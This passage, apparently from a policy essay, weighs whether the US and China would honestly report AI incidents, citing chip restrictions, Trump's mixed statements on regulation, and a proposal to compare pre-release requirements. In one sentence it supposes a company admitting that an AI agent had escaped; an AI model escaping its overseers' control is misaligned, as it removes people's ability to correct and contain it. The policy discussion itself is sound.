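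The best argument against starting with reports is that countries may be punished for reporting honestly. In the same interview in which Bessent announced the agreement on military AI, he called for keeping America's lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said were being used in cyberattacks. If China reported that two of its models had scored above human experts on a biological weapons test, American officials would have another argument for restricting its chips. A Chinese official who foresaw this would choose the general answer, or make sure nobody ran the test. American companies have a similar incentive, since one that admitted an agent had escaped could expect the Chinese press to report it. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) said the new chip restrictions would test a fragile détente, so this problem seems unlikely to go away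 soon.

Others doubt that voluntary disclosure would be enough, even if honest. Yuyuan Tantian wanted consequences for a side that failed to report an incident. Trump has moved in the opposite direction, at least in public. VOA quoted him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, but *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, a Bloomberg story in Mint, reports that he also told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted regulations. Because he has taken both positions, a binding duty to report looks unlikely, but voluntary reporting could continue under either one.

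Reports could also become a substitute for limits, as some critics think happened among the five nuclear-weapon states. The danger is smaller for AI for now, because there are no negotiations over limits for the reports to replace. It would grow if either government began citing its report as a reason not to discuss what its companies may release.

Gilad Abiri, who wrote the Caixin column, suggests that the dialogue's next topic should be what developers must do before they release a system. It is a good choice for a first exchange because both sides already have rules to describe. China could explain what a company submits when it files a chatbot, and the Americans could explain what California requires. Neither would have to reveal a test score or the location of a chip. The useful part would be the follow-up questions, such as how many models the regulator had turned down and why.
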